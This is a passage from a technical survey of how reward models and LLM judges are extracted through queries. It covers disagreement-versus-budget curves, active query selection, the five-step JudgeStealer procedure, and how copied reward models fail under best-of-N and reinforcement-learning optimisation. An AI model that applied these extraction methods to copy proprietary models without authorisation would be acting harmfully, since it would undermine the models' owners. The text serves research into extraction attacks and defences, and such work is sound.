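### The three parts of the curve

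A plot of disagreement against the number of queries typically has a flat start, a falling stretch and a floor. At the start, the answers are too few to change the substitute much. Its disagreement stays near 50% if it began as a general language model with a random output layer, or near that of the existing reward model it was built from. In the falling stretch, a common approximation is

$$E(n) = E_\infty + A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

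where *E*(*n*) is the disagreement after *n* queries, *E*∞ is the floor, *A* sets the height of the curve above the floor, and α is the rate of decline. An inverse square root has α = 0.5.

The floor is the disagreement that remains however many queries of the same kind the extractor makes. One cause is the substitute's limited capacity. Gao and colleagues trained two further substitutes with fewer than 3 million parameters, and both stayed near chance. Another cause is noise in the target's answers on the test pairs and in the substitute's training. Jagielski and colleagues found that even models trained on identical data disagree. Random errors in the training labels matter less, because they slow the decline in disagreement but average out if they follow the Bradley–Terry model. The remaining cause is a mismatch between the queries and the text the substitute will be used on. The substitute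 trained on generated images in *Attackers Can Do Better* had this problem, and more generated images would not necessarily have solved it.

The effect of a smaller budget depends heavily on the floor, as an invented example shows. Suppose disagreement is 14% at 20,000 queries, the floor is 10%, and the gap between them shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of queries. The gap is then 4 points at 20,000 queries, 8 points at 5,000 and 16 points at 1,250, so disagreement rises from 14% to 18% and then 26%. The table adds a lower and a higher floor.

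| Queries | Floor of 5% | Floor of 10% | Floor of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 41% | 26% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 23% | 18% | 16% |
| 20,000 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 80,000 | 9.5% | 12% | 13% |

All three substitutes agree with the target about equally at 20,000 queries. Cutting the budget to 1,250 lowers agreement by 27 points for the substitute with the lowest floor, but by only 6 for the one with the highest. A substitute close to its floor can lose most of its queries with little drop in agreement, and it also gains little from more queries.

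The formula fails at very small budgets. With a 10% floor, it gives 50% disagreement at 200 queries and more than 50% below that. If the substitute started as a reward model that disagreed with the target on 26% of pairs, the formula would give a higher disagreement rate than that at any budget below 1,250 queries.

An extractor can estimate the curve without further queries by training substitutes on a sixteenth, a quarter and all of the answers, then testing each on the same pairs. If disagreement falls from 26% to 18% to 14%, the second drop is half the first. If that pattern continues, each further quadrupling of the number of answers would halve the drop, to 2 points, then 1, and so on. These drops add up to 4 points, so disagreement would level off at 10%.

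However, the estimated floor is sensitive to small errors in the last measurement. If that measurement had been 15%, the same calculation would give a floor of 13.2%, and if it had been 13%, a floor of 4.7%. A difference of one percentage point is well within the margin of error for 1,000 test pairs. Using more test pairs and repeating the training on different subsets would help, but the curve is always more reliable between the measured budgets than beyond them.

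### Can more queries make the copy worse?

In principle, a larger query budget shouldn't lower the best fidelity an extractor can achieve, because someone with 10,000 answers can always train on just 1,000 of them. Their substitute can still match the target less closely if they train on all 10,000 and the training goes badly.

This seems to have happened in the October 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, which copied a language model's written answers. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every substitute started as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For two of the methods, SeqKD and SODA, each smaller set of queries was part of the next larger one, so the sets differed only in size. The researchers measured fidelity on 3,000 other prompts with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the wording of two texts. Higher scores mean greater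 similarity, and the rescaled version they used can fall below zero.

| Method | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries | Fidelity, 10,000 queries | Repetition, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 46% |
| SODA | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 | 41% |
| Model Leeching | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 | 5% |
| QEDKS | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 | 12% |

The last column gives the share of four-token sequences in a response that repeat an earlier one. It was about 12% for all four methods at 100 queries.

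SeqKD trains on the target's full answers, and SODA trains the resulting substitute further to prefer the target's answers to its own. At 10,000 queries, both produced highly repetitive text, which would make it less similar to the target's. Their average accuracy on six sets of test questions hardly changed, at 60.5% for SeqKD and 61.4% for SODA. Model Leeching keeps only the extracted answer and discards the surrounding text, so its substitute learns to write differently from the target. A substitute reward model outputs only a number, so neither repetition nor a missing explanation has a direct counterpart in its scores.

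The number of training steps also changed with the budget. SeqKD made one pass over the answers and updated the substitute after every 32, which means about 3 updates with 100 queries and about 313 with 10,000, assuming a single processor. After 3 updates, the substitute was presumably still almost identical to its starting model, which belongs to the same family as the target. Much of the fidelity at 100 queries may therefore have existed before extraction began, and the drop at 10,000 could reflect damage from longer training. The researchers did not tune the settings of the trainable layers separately for each budget. Gao and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by comparing equal numbers of steps on different amounts of data, and more data clearly helped in their test.

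Poor training settings can also harm a substitute reward model, as the collapse on a second pass over the data in *Command A* showed. If agreement falls as the budget grows, the extractor should first retune the learning rate and the number of passes on validation pairs, then check whether the new queries come from a different source. A substitute that learned almost nothing from 100 queries could look like a success unless its agreement is compared with that of the untrained starting model.

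## Getting more from each query

Suppose a target lowers its score for factual errors and for extra length, and an extractor wants to know how many extra words lower the score as much as one error. The number is between 0 and 1,024. The extractor writes two responses to the same prompt, one with an error and one without it but 512 words longer, and asks the target which is better. If the target prefers the longer response, an error lowers the score more than 512 extra words do, and the next comparison uses 768. Otherwise it uses 256. Each answer halves the range, so ten comparisons narrow it to a single word. Picking the lengths at random would take about 2,000 comparisons to get as close, because most would soon fall outside the remaining range and reveal nothing new.

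Researchers call this active learning: the extractor chooses each query in the light of earlier answers.

### From one feature to many

The same idea works when the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features and the answers contain no noise. The extractor fits a boundary to the first few comparisons, then queries only pairs in a band around it, where the current substitute scores the two items almost equally. It then refits the boundary, narrows the band, and repeats. This works because pairs outside the band would add little information. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) proves that if two boundaries differ by a small angle, nearly all the pairs on which they disagree lie in a band around either one, and the band's width is proportional to the angle.

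Write ε for the disagreement the extractor will accept and δ for the chance of failing to reach it. Up to constant factors, the number of hard labels required is

$$\text{chosen: } \Big(d + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta} + \ln\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{random: } \frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Lowering the substitute's disagreement with its target from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many random comparisons, but only about one and a half times as many chosen ones.

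The result requires a favourable distribution of pairs. Balcan and Long assume a log-concave distribution, a class that includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution over any convex region. If the features of a prompt's responses follow a Gaussian distribution, so do the differences between them, but the features of real text may not be Gaussian.

Active learning doesn't help much in other cases, such as finding a reward model's isolated faults. A target might match a public reward model on 9,999 topics and prefer the worse response on one other. A comparison on one topic gives no information about the rest, so the extractor has to try them one at a time, about 5,000 on average. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) shows that with little noise, the number of labels needed depends largely on the "star number", which is roughly the number of separate places where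 a single deviation of this kind could occur.

It also matters less when the target returns exact scores, since the extractor can then solve for the weights of a linear reward directly.

### Noise and changing features

Bisection leads the extractor towards the closest pairs, and under the Bradley–Terry model these pairs have the noisiest answers. At a score difference of 0.1, the target prefers the better response with probability 0.525. Distinguishing this from a coin toss takes about 1,500 answers, and at a difference of 0.05 it takes about 6,100. Each further halving of the error takes four times as many answers, just as it does with random queries. Choosing comparisons well can still lower the total by a constant factor. Balcan and Long extend their results to noisy answers, but only if the error rate on every pair stays below some fixed rate under 50%, and under Bradley–Terry it approaches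 50% as the score difference shrinks.

With noisy answers, then, the closest pair is not the best one to ask about. For a reward with one feature, the information that a comparison gives about the feature's weight (its Fisher information) is

$$I = p(1-p)\,x^2$$

where *x* is the difference in the feature and *p* is the probability that the target prefers the first response. If the weight is 1, the information is 0.06 at a difference of 0.5, peaks at 0.44 at a difference of 2.4, and falls back to 0.17 at a difference of 5. Two nearly identical responses have little to distinguish them, while with a very wide gap the extractor already knows the answer. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose comparisons for reward models by Fisher information, and conclude that a good set combines varied responses with moderate reward differences. They found the method effective and stable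 on several language models and datasets.

Comparing responses to different prompts improved labelling efficiency further. Such comparisons would also show how reward levels differ between prompts, which same-prompt comparisons leave out, but many targets accept only responses to the same prompt.

A fine-tuned substitute's features also change as it trains, so a pair near the boundary in one round may be far from it in the next. Shen and colleagues apply the theory only to the final linear layer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also trains a reward head, on comparisons chosen in batches of 50. Batches save training time but can waste queries, since the 50 most uncertain pairs may all provide nearly the same information.

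The selection also depends on how well the substitute estimates its own uncertainty. A substitute that is confidently wrong about some kind of response may never query it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared chosen with random queries for several methods of estimating uncertainty, measuring the likelihood that the learned reward assigned to preferences during training. Choosing queries clearly helped with three methods, including an ensemble of networks. It did not help with a fourth, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and with the paper's own method, chosen queries only matched random ones.

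### Tests against random choice

The largest reported reduction in queries comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. The target was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which stood in for human raters and picked the preferred response in each pair at random, using its Bradley–Terry probabilities. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in training wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the target's preference for every pair. The researchers then queried the pair on which the 100 predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a remark was positive or negative, this rule chose "positive" against "Neutral" and ranked "Positive" against "Positive sentiment" as the least useful pair.

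With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the resulting language model performed as well as one trained conventionally on 200,000. Choosing which pairs to compare accounts for only part of that gain. The new method also kept updating both the language model and the learned reward model as answers arrived, whereas the conventional method took all its responses from the original language model. Even with random pairs, updating did much better than the conventional method. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving for a million comparisons, but this is an extrapolation. They measured how often the target preferred the trained language model's responses to the original's, rather than how often the learned reward model agreed with the target.

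Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from selecting queries instead of choosing them at random. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The targets that labelled the comparisons included an 8-billion-parameter reward model and three versions of GPT-5. The researchers selected the prompts on which the language model was least certain, then the response pairs with the widest predicted reward gap. This gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They suggest that pretraining leaves little for selection to improve, and that a language model's own responses are already informative enough. They tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule did help with Gemma 2B, which lost much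 of its general ability in some runs with random pairs.

Only one of the recent comparisons tests many selection rules on reward models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models, used each rule to choose one pair per prompt, and had a language-model judge label the pair. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each resulting dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. The untrained model scored 29.0%. They treat differences under 2 points as noise.

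| Rule for choosing the pair | Improvement in points |
|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 |
| InfoMax: greatest uncertainty about which is better | 29.7 |
| DTS: two responses that could each be the best | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB: a strong response and its closest rival | 23.0 |
| DRTS: one that could be the best, one that could be the worst | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB: widest gap on optimistic estimates | 33.9 |

InfoMax is closest to the theory of active learning, but its advantage over random choice is just within the noise. DTS and MaxMinLCB tend to pair two good responses, and both did worse than random. The two best rules pair responses that differ widely in quality, the opposite of what Balcan and Long advise. Melikidze and colleagues explain that comparing clearly different responses gives a less noisy training signal than comparing similarly strong ones.

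This explanation may not carry over to extraction, because wide gaps lose part of their advantage when the target's answers contain no noise. RewardBench 2 also measures accuracy, and a substitute could score well by learning from obvious cases without learning how the target decides close ones. The saving in labels was modest too, since the best rules needed 40,000 pairs to match a reward model trained on the complete dataset of about 60,000 pairs without active selection. The paper's headline figure of one sixth of the data applies to language models.

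Selection did help a reward model that judges the individual steps of a solution. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compared 256,000 selected examples with the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million. Training on the selected examples gave significantly better results on a test of finding mistakes. The training loss on them was also higher, which suggests they were harder. However, 256,000 examples is a very large number for extraction, and the test again measured accuracy.

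### JudgeStealer

Unlike these researchers, Sun and colleagues set out to copy the target. Their method, JudgeStealer, saves queries both by active selection and by deriving several training labels from each answer. It queries the target only for scores of single responses, which prompted judges give as whole numbers from 1 to 10. The substitute is a language model that keeps its ordinary output layer. Depending on the prompt, it predicts a score, picks the better of two responses (or reports a tie), or ranks three. The procedure has five steps.

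1. Collect three responses to each prompt, from three models drawn at random out of 25.
2. Have the target score all three responses for 80 random prompts, and train the substitute on the scores.
3. Draw 100 more prompts at random, rate each with the formula below, query the target on the 20 with the highest ratings, and train again. Repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Convert the scores into comparisons and rankings, and train the substitute on the comparisons and then on the rankings.
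5. Train once more on the scores, comparisons and rankings together.

For a prompt with its three responses, written *G*, the rating is

$$\Gamma(G) = 1.0\,D(G) + 0.25\,U(G) + 1.0\,B(G)$$

*D*, the diversity term, is the distance from *G* to the most similar prompt already queried. To compute it, a separate model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The extractor first discards the most isolated tenth of the candidates, because the most distant texts are often just odd. *U* is uncertainty, the entropy of the substitute's predicted scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

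*B*, the suspected bias, is the average of two tests. The first adds an empty phrase to the start of each response and measures how much the predicted score rises. The second swaps two responses and measures how much the predicted choice changes. The published formula doesn't specify whether it matches the outcomes by response or by position, and only matching by response would measure position bias. Both tests measure bias in the substitute, not in the target. The substitute should copy a bias if the target has it, and querying the target helps show whether it does.

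The rating weights diversity more heavily than uncertainty. Suppose one candidate has *D* = 0.30 and *U* = 0.80, another has *D* = 0.45 and *U* = 0.30, and both have *B* = 0.05. Their ratings are 0.55 and 0.575, so the extractor chooses the second, although the substitute's uncertainty about it is much lower.

JudgeStealer also smooths the scores before training. If the target gives a response a 7, an ordinary label puts all the probability on 7, so predicting 8 is no better than predicting 2. Sun and colleagues mix this label with a bell curve centred on 7. At the initial setting, 7 keeps 94% of the probability while 6 and 8 get 2.4% each. The substitute adjusts the strength of the smoothing during training.

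In the main experiments with GPT-5.4, the budget of 600 scores covered three responses to each of 200 prompts. These scores yield up to 600 comparisons and 200 rankings without further queries. The judges' scores agreed with their direct comparisons 88.7% of the time on average, so about one derived comparison in nine contradicts what the target would have answered if asked directly. A reward model that compares responses only by scoring them separately has no such mismatch.

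To measure what the conversion loses, Sun and colleagues used the 600 queries for random direct comparisons instead. On prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, this substitute agreed with GPT-5.4's choices on 83.2% of pairs, compared with 77.1% for JudgeStealer. On a second set, GPT4All, it agreed on 75.3%, compared with 78.3% for JudgeStealer. Extractors therefore have no clear reason to ask for scores unless they need a substitute that predicts scores. The substitute trained on comparisons predicted the exact score only 2.5% of the time on Alpaca and 14.6% on GPT4All.

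### Results on a reward model and on prompted judges

UniRRM, the one dedicated reward model among the targets, has 8 billion parameters and gives scores from 1 to 5. Using Alpaca prompts, JudgeStealer trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 substitute that agreed with UniRRM on 83.56% of pairs, compared with 77.70% for Lion, the best competing method. Lion also adapts its queries, by generating instructions that are hard for the substitute. JudgeStealer's substitute picked the same best response out of three as UniRRM on 79.7% of prompts, where guessing would give 33%. Its scores differed from UniRRM's by 0.64 points on average, almost the same as Lion's 0.65. With a smaller Llama substitute, pairwise agreement was 76.55% for JudgeStealer and 68.70% for Lion.

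A difference of nearly six points is probably real if there were at least 1,000 test pairs. Sun and colleagues don't report that number, the query budget for UniRRM, or how well the substitute agreed with the target before training.

The table gives pairwise agreement for the Qwen3 substitute on every target. The random baseline picks prompts at random and divides its queries among scores, comparisons and rankings.

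| Target | Alpaca, random baseline | Alpaca, JudgeStealer | GPT4All, random baseline | GPT4All, JudgeStealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRRM | 76.7% | 83.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.3% | 77.1% | 42.3% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.9% | 76.2% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.7% | 83.8% | 79.4% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.6% | 85.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |

The improvement is large for GPT-5.4 and modest for the other targets, except that the random baseline did better with Claude on Alpaca. The highest accuracy for single scores in the paper's abstract, 73.3% against DeepSeek V4 Pro, counts a prediction as correct if it is within one point of the target's score. The substitute predicted the exact score 54.0% of the time.

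### Where the improvement comes from

Sun and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, with GPT-5.4 as the target and Qwen3 as the substitute. On GPT4All, pairwise agreement was 42.3% for the random baseline, 74.0% for the method without selection, and 78.3% for the full method. Selection therefore contributes 4.3 points of the 36-point gain over the baseline, or about an eighth. On Alpaca, it raises agreement from 75.8% to 77.1%, only 1.3 points of a gain of nearly 21.

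Even these small effects may be partly chance. On GPT4All, selecting by diversity, uncertainty or bias alone gave between 78.0% and 78.2%, about the same as using all three together. On Alpaca, each signal alone did very slightly better than the combination. If the three signals picked up different kinds of useful prompt, combining them should help more than this. The same pattern would appear if the run without selection had happened to draw poor prompts, and Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs to rule this out. Selection also had limited scope, because with 600 scores the formula chooses only 120 of the 200 prompts. Selection took 15 of the procedure's 66 minutes.

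Smoothing and the final round of joint training don't explain the rest. On GPT4All, removing smoothing lowered pairwise agreement by 0.7 points, and removing joint training lowered it by 1.1. Joint training matters much more for single scores, where exact accuracy fell from 36.1% to 24.0% without it, apparently because training on comparisons degraded the substitute's ability to score.

Most of the improvement over the random baseline probably comes from converting scores to comparisons. With the conversion, all 600 queries help teach the substitute to compare, whereas only some of the baseline's queries are comparisons. The substitute trained on 600 random direct comparisons, without selection or conversion, reached 75.3% on GPT4All, 33 points above the baseline, which supports this explanation.

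A substitute with a scalar output layer would need the conversion less, because it compares responses by their scores and doesn't have to answer a comparison prompt. When Sun and colleagues trained the language-model substitute on scores alone and then asked it to compare responses, it agreed with GPT-5.4 on only 17.1% of Alpaca pairs. That is worse than guessing among the three possible answers, so it had probably not learned how to answer a comparison prompt.

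Two other changes had larger effects than selection. One was replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the 4-billion one, which raised agreement by about 11 points on Alpaca and 9 on GPT4All. Even larger models improved pairwise agreement only slightly more, although their predicted scores kept getting closer to the target's.

The other change was to have GPT-5.4 explain its reasoning before each score and to train the substitute on the explanations as well. JudgeStealer then reached 87.7% on Alpaca and 88.6% on GPT4All, and the random baseline reached 85.2% and 87.5%. A third model, Qwen3-8B, wrote explanations for the derived comparisons and rankings, which may account for part of these results. Most dedicated reward models return no explanation, so an extractor usually can't get the same benefit from them.

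### From 270 scores to 5,400

Sun and colleagues also varied the query budget from 0.5% to 10% of the available prompts. They had 18,000 prompts for GPT-5.4 with three responses each, so the budget ranged from 90 prompts (270 scores) to 1,800 prompts (5,400 scores). It is unclear from their description whether the 18,000 prompts are for each dataset or for both together. If they are split equally between the two, the range for each dataset is 135 to 2,700 scores.

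At the smallest budget, the substitute agreed with GPT-5.4 on more than 70% of pairs, and about half of its scores were within one point of the target's. With 600 scores, it agreed on 77% to 78% of pairs, and about 60% of its scores were within one point. Larger budgets further improved its comparisons and rankings more than its single scores. Sun and colleagues suggest that learning how responses relate to one another requires more varied examples.

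Active selection contributed almost nothing to the result at the smallest budget, because the method picks its first 80 prompts at random and at most 10 of the 90 came from the formula. Pretraining may account for much of the 70%. This sweep used GPT-5.4 as the target, and Sun and colleagues did not repeat it with UniRRM, whose continuous scores could produce a different curve.

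## What the budget does when the substitute is optimised against

Someone who extracts a reward model to replace it will use the substitute to choose between responses or to train a language model. Both uses favour responses that the substitute scores highly, including some that it overrates. Stronger selection picks more of these overrated responses, so the target's score can level off or fall while the substitute's keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Average agreement between the two models is a poor predictor of it, because that average mostly reflects ordinary responses that selection would discard.

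Best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, gives a simple example. Suppose the target's scores for responses to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A faulty substitute copies these scores exactly except on one response in a thousand, a kind of nonsense that the target scores at −3 and the substitute at 6. A noisy substitute has no such fault, but random errors on every response reduce its correlation with the target to 0.9. The faulty substitute ranks 99.8% of pairs the same way as the target, and the noisy one 86%. The table gives the average scores of the responses they pick.

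| N | Faulty substitute's own score | Target's score, faulty substitute | Target's score, noisy substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 2.84 | 1.98 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.99 | −0.71 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 6.00 | −3.00 | 3.47 |

The faulty substitute is the better choice up to N = 16 but much worse at N = 1,000, where it picks nonsense 63% of the time. In a test set of 1,000 random pairs, only about two would include the nonsense.

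Selecting with the noisy substitute gains 90% as much as selecting with the target itself, however large N is. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that agreement would then determine how much over-optimisation to expect. They tested this prediction with ten 8-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on the same data with a different share of the labels reversed, and used each in turn as the target for the other nine. When the target was the model trained on unaltered labels, its score hardly fell as N grew. When the target was a model trained with 15% of labels reversed, its score fell noticeably for nearly every substitute, although some of these substitutes agreed with their target about as closely as some did with the first target. Real substitutes can therefore have errors of both kinds.

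### A limit on the gain

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in their experiment with a gold reward model that the target's score rises with the square root of the KL divergence but eventually falls. The KL divergence measures how far selection moves the distribution of responses away from the original language model's. For best-of-N it is conventionally calculated as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues had no formula for how the number of comparisons affects the gain, but Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model of the problem.

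Their model has a fixed collection of possible responses. The target's rewards for them are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability *p*, independently of the others and of its reward. The extractor has the target's answers to *M* comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up later. The original language model picks a relevant response without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. Write Δ for the gain, the amount above μ that a selection based on the comparisons earns, and *K* for the limit on its average KL divergence from the original language model. Then

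$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from *K* follows from a standard inequality. If *P* and *Q* are two probability distributions, the average of any quantity *f* under *P* is at most the KL divergence of *P* from *Q* plus ln E[*e*^*f*] under *Q*. Let *P* describe the selection and *Q* the original language model, and let *f* be *t* times the chosen response's reward above μ, where *t* is any positive number. Under *Q* the reward is Gaussian, so the logarithm is at most *t*²σ²/2. Dividing by *t* gives

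$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

The limit from *M* comes from counting responses. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, and on average at most 2*pM* of these are relevant to the prompt. The extractor knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one gives an average reward of μ, which is no gain. At best, the extractor finds the highest-reward relevant response in the comparisons. Let *Z* be that response's reward above μ, or 0 if none exceeds μ. Since *e*^(*tZ*) is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding exponentials for these relevant responses, its average is at most (1 + 2*pM*)*e*^(*t*²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives the same expression as before with ln(1 + 2*pM*) in place of *K*, and minimising over *t* completes the proof.

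This argument doesn't depend on the labels, so it holds whether the answers are noisy or exact. It would still hold if the extractor saw the exact score of every response in the comparisons. Better answers can bring the extractor closer to the limit but can't raise it.

Aouad and colleagues also show that an extractor can come close to the upper limit on the gain. The extractor takes about √(2*M*) responses and compares every pair, which gives a complete ranking if the answers are exact. For each prompt, it draws about *e*^*K* of the relevant responses at random and chooses the highest-ranked one. When *K* and the number of relevant comparisons are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. With noisy answers, ranking the responses by their share of wins works nearly as well, but it takes more comparisons to average out the noise.

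If σ = 1 and *p* = 0.01, for example, 1,000 comparisons limit the gain to 2.47. Selection reaches that limit at a KL divergence of 3.0, which is roughly what choosing the best of 56 responses produces. With 4,000 comparisons the limit is 2.96, only a fifth higher.

The bound levels off but never falls, so it doesn't explain why the target's score can drop. It also assumes that one response's reward carries no information about another's, but a trained reward model is useful because it can score responses it has never seen. Aouad and colleagues treat *p* as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons carry over between prompts. The theorem therefore suggests a shape for the curve, but only an experiment can show whether real substitutes follow it.

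### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with the 70-billion-parameter target and the three substitute sizes described earlier. They took the training responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model and used no response in more than one pair. They trained substitutes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, making one pass over the data with the pairwise logistic loss.

To test the substitutes, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and scored them all with the target and the substitutes. For each substitute, they recorded the highest average target score it reached at any N they tried, up to 8,192. They then fitted curves of the form *a* + *b f*(*M*) to these peak gains for ten budgets. R² is the share of the variation among the ten gains that a curve accounts for.

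| Substitute | Labels | Selection | √ln *M* | ln *M* | √*M* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The reweighting test weights each of the 8,192 responses by an exponential function of the substitute's score. This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty, without training a language model.

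The results clearly rule out a gain proportional to *M* or √*M*. The evidence for √ln *M* over ln *M* is much weaker. For the 0.6-billion substitute the two fit about equally well, and with noisy labels ln *M* fits slightly better. For the two larger substitutes with exact labels, tests across prompts favoured √ln *M*. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range. If they match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. All four curves rise without limit, and Aouad and colleagues did not test one that approaches a ceiling, as agreement usually does.

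The theorem assumes Gaussian rewards, but the target's scores were skewed towards low values on all four test prompts examined, so the formula's good fit doesn't seem to depend on that assumption.

### What remains after a cut

If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln *M*, reducing the budget from 300,000 comparisons to 600 would preserve

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 600}{\ln 300{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{6.40}{12.61}} \approx 0.71$$

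or 71% of the peak gain, with 0.2% of the queries. If it were proportional to √*M*, only 4% would remain.

The 71% comes from setting the fitted curve's intercept, *a*, to zero, and is not a measured result. With the intercept included, the share that remains is (*a* + 2.53*b*)/(*a* + 3.55*b*), which is 50% if *a* is −1.5*b* and zero if *a* is −2.53*b*. R² doesn't help determine *a*, because it measures how closely the curve follows the points, not how high they are. The theorem also leaves the share uncertain, because the share depends on *p*. The limit for 600 comparisons is 54% of the limit for 300,000 if *p* = 0.01, and 35% if *p* = 0.001.

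The table compares proportional growth with the extreme case in which 600 comparisons produce no gain at all.

| Comparisons | √ln *M*, no intercept | √ln *M*, no gain at 600 | √*M*, no intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75,000 | 94% | 80% | 50% |
| 38,400 | 91% | 70% | 36% |
| 4,800 | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| 600 | 71% | 0% | 4% |

The intercept matters little when the budget is cut moderately. An extractor limited to a quarter of the 300,000 comparisons would keep between 80% and 94% of the gain if the intercept is between these two cases. With a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, which is more typical of extraction, the formula alone isn't enough to tell whether the loss would be small or nearly total.

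A large loss at 600 comparisons is plausible given how the substitutes were trained. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest budget allowed only one update to a model whose output layer began with random weights. The 600 comparisons also came from only two prompts, because Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt and varied the budget by changing the number of prompts. From the smallest budget to the largest, the numbers of comparisons, prompts and updates therefore all grew 500-fold. An extractor with 600 queries would normally spread them over hundreds of prompts and make smaller updates, and might do considerably better. Training on 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts might also be no better than training on far fewer comparisons from the same prompts.

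Aouad and colleagues also chose the best N for each substitute using the target's scores for all the test responses, more than a million in total. An extractor has to choose N with far fewer queries, and a bad choice would lower the gain.

These gains are also only a rough guide to agreement. Under the Gaussian assumption, and with N fixed, the gain is proportional to the correlation between the two models' scores. If a substitute's gain fell to 71% of its former level, a correlation of 0.9 would fall to 0.64, and agreement would fall from 86% to 72%. The conversion is rough because each substitute in the experiment had its own best N, and because a few overrated responses can reduce the gain without noticeably affecting agreement.

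Finally, both selection methods choose among responses that the original language model has already written. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, which can then produce responses that were very unlikely before and that the substitute badly overrates. Reweighting 8,192 responses can't reach a KL divergence above 9.0, and language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes far exceed that. Aouad and colleagues leave such training to future work.

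### Whether agreement predicts the result

An extractor who plans to use best-of-N can choose between substitutes fairly well by their agreement with the target, without running the optimisation. Wen and colleagues measured each substitute's agreement with the target, then calculated the target reward gained by optimising against the substitute as a share of the reward gained by optimising against the target directly. The rank correlation between agreement and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. Substitutes with similar agreement could still produce quite different results.

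These correlations depended on the test pairs. Agreement predicted PPO results best when each pair combined a high-ranked response with a middling one, while pairs of middling and poor responses worked better for best-of-N. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises harder, so the order of the best responses matters more. For a fixed number of scored responses, testing several per prompt was generally more informative than testing two per prompt on more prompts. Calibration hardly predicted results, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

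*RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents the public test set of that name, reports a similar contrast for accuracy. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on the test set correlated at 0.87 with performance when each model picked the best of 16 responses. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, very inaccurate models did worse, but those with scores from about 50 to 68 produced language models of similar quality. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. An extractor who builds a substitute on one base model and uses it to train another could see the same drop.

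Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why even perfect agreement on the order of responses may not be enough for reinforcement learning. How much an update raises the probability of an above-average response depends on how far above average it scores. Suppose a language model nearly always writes A, B or C, and almost never D. A substitute that scores them 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and −5 has the same order as the target in the earlier example, where A scored 1.5 points more than C. Best-of-N would pick A every time with either model. In reinforcement learning, however, the language model improves very slowly with the substitute because A and C score almost the same.

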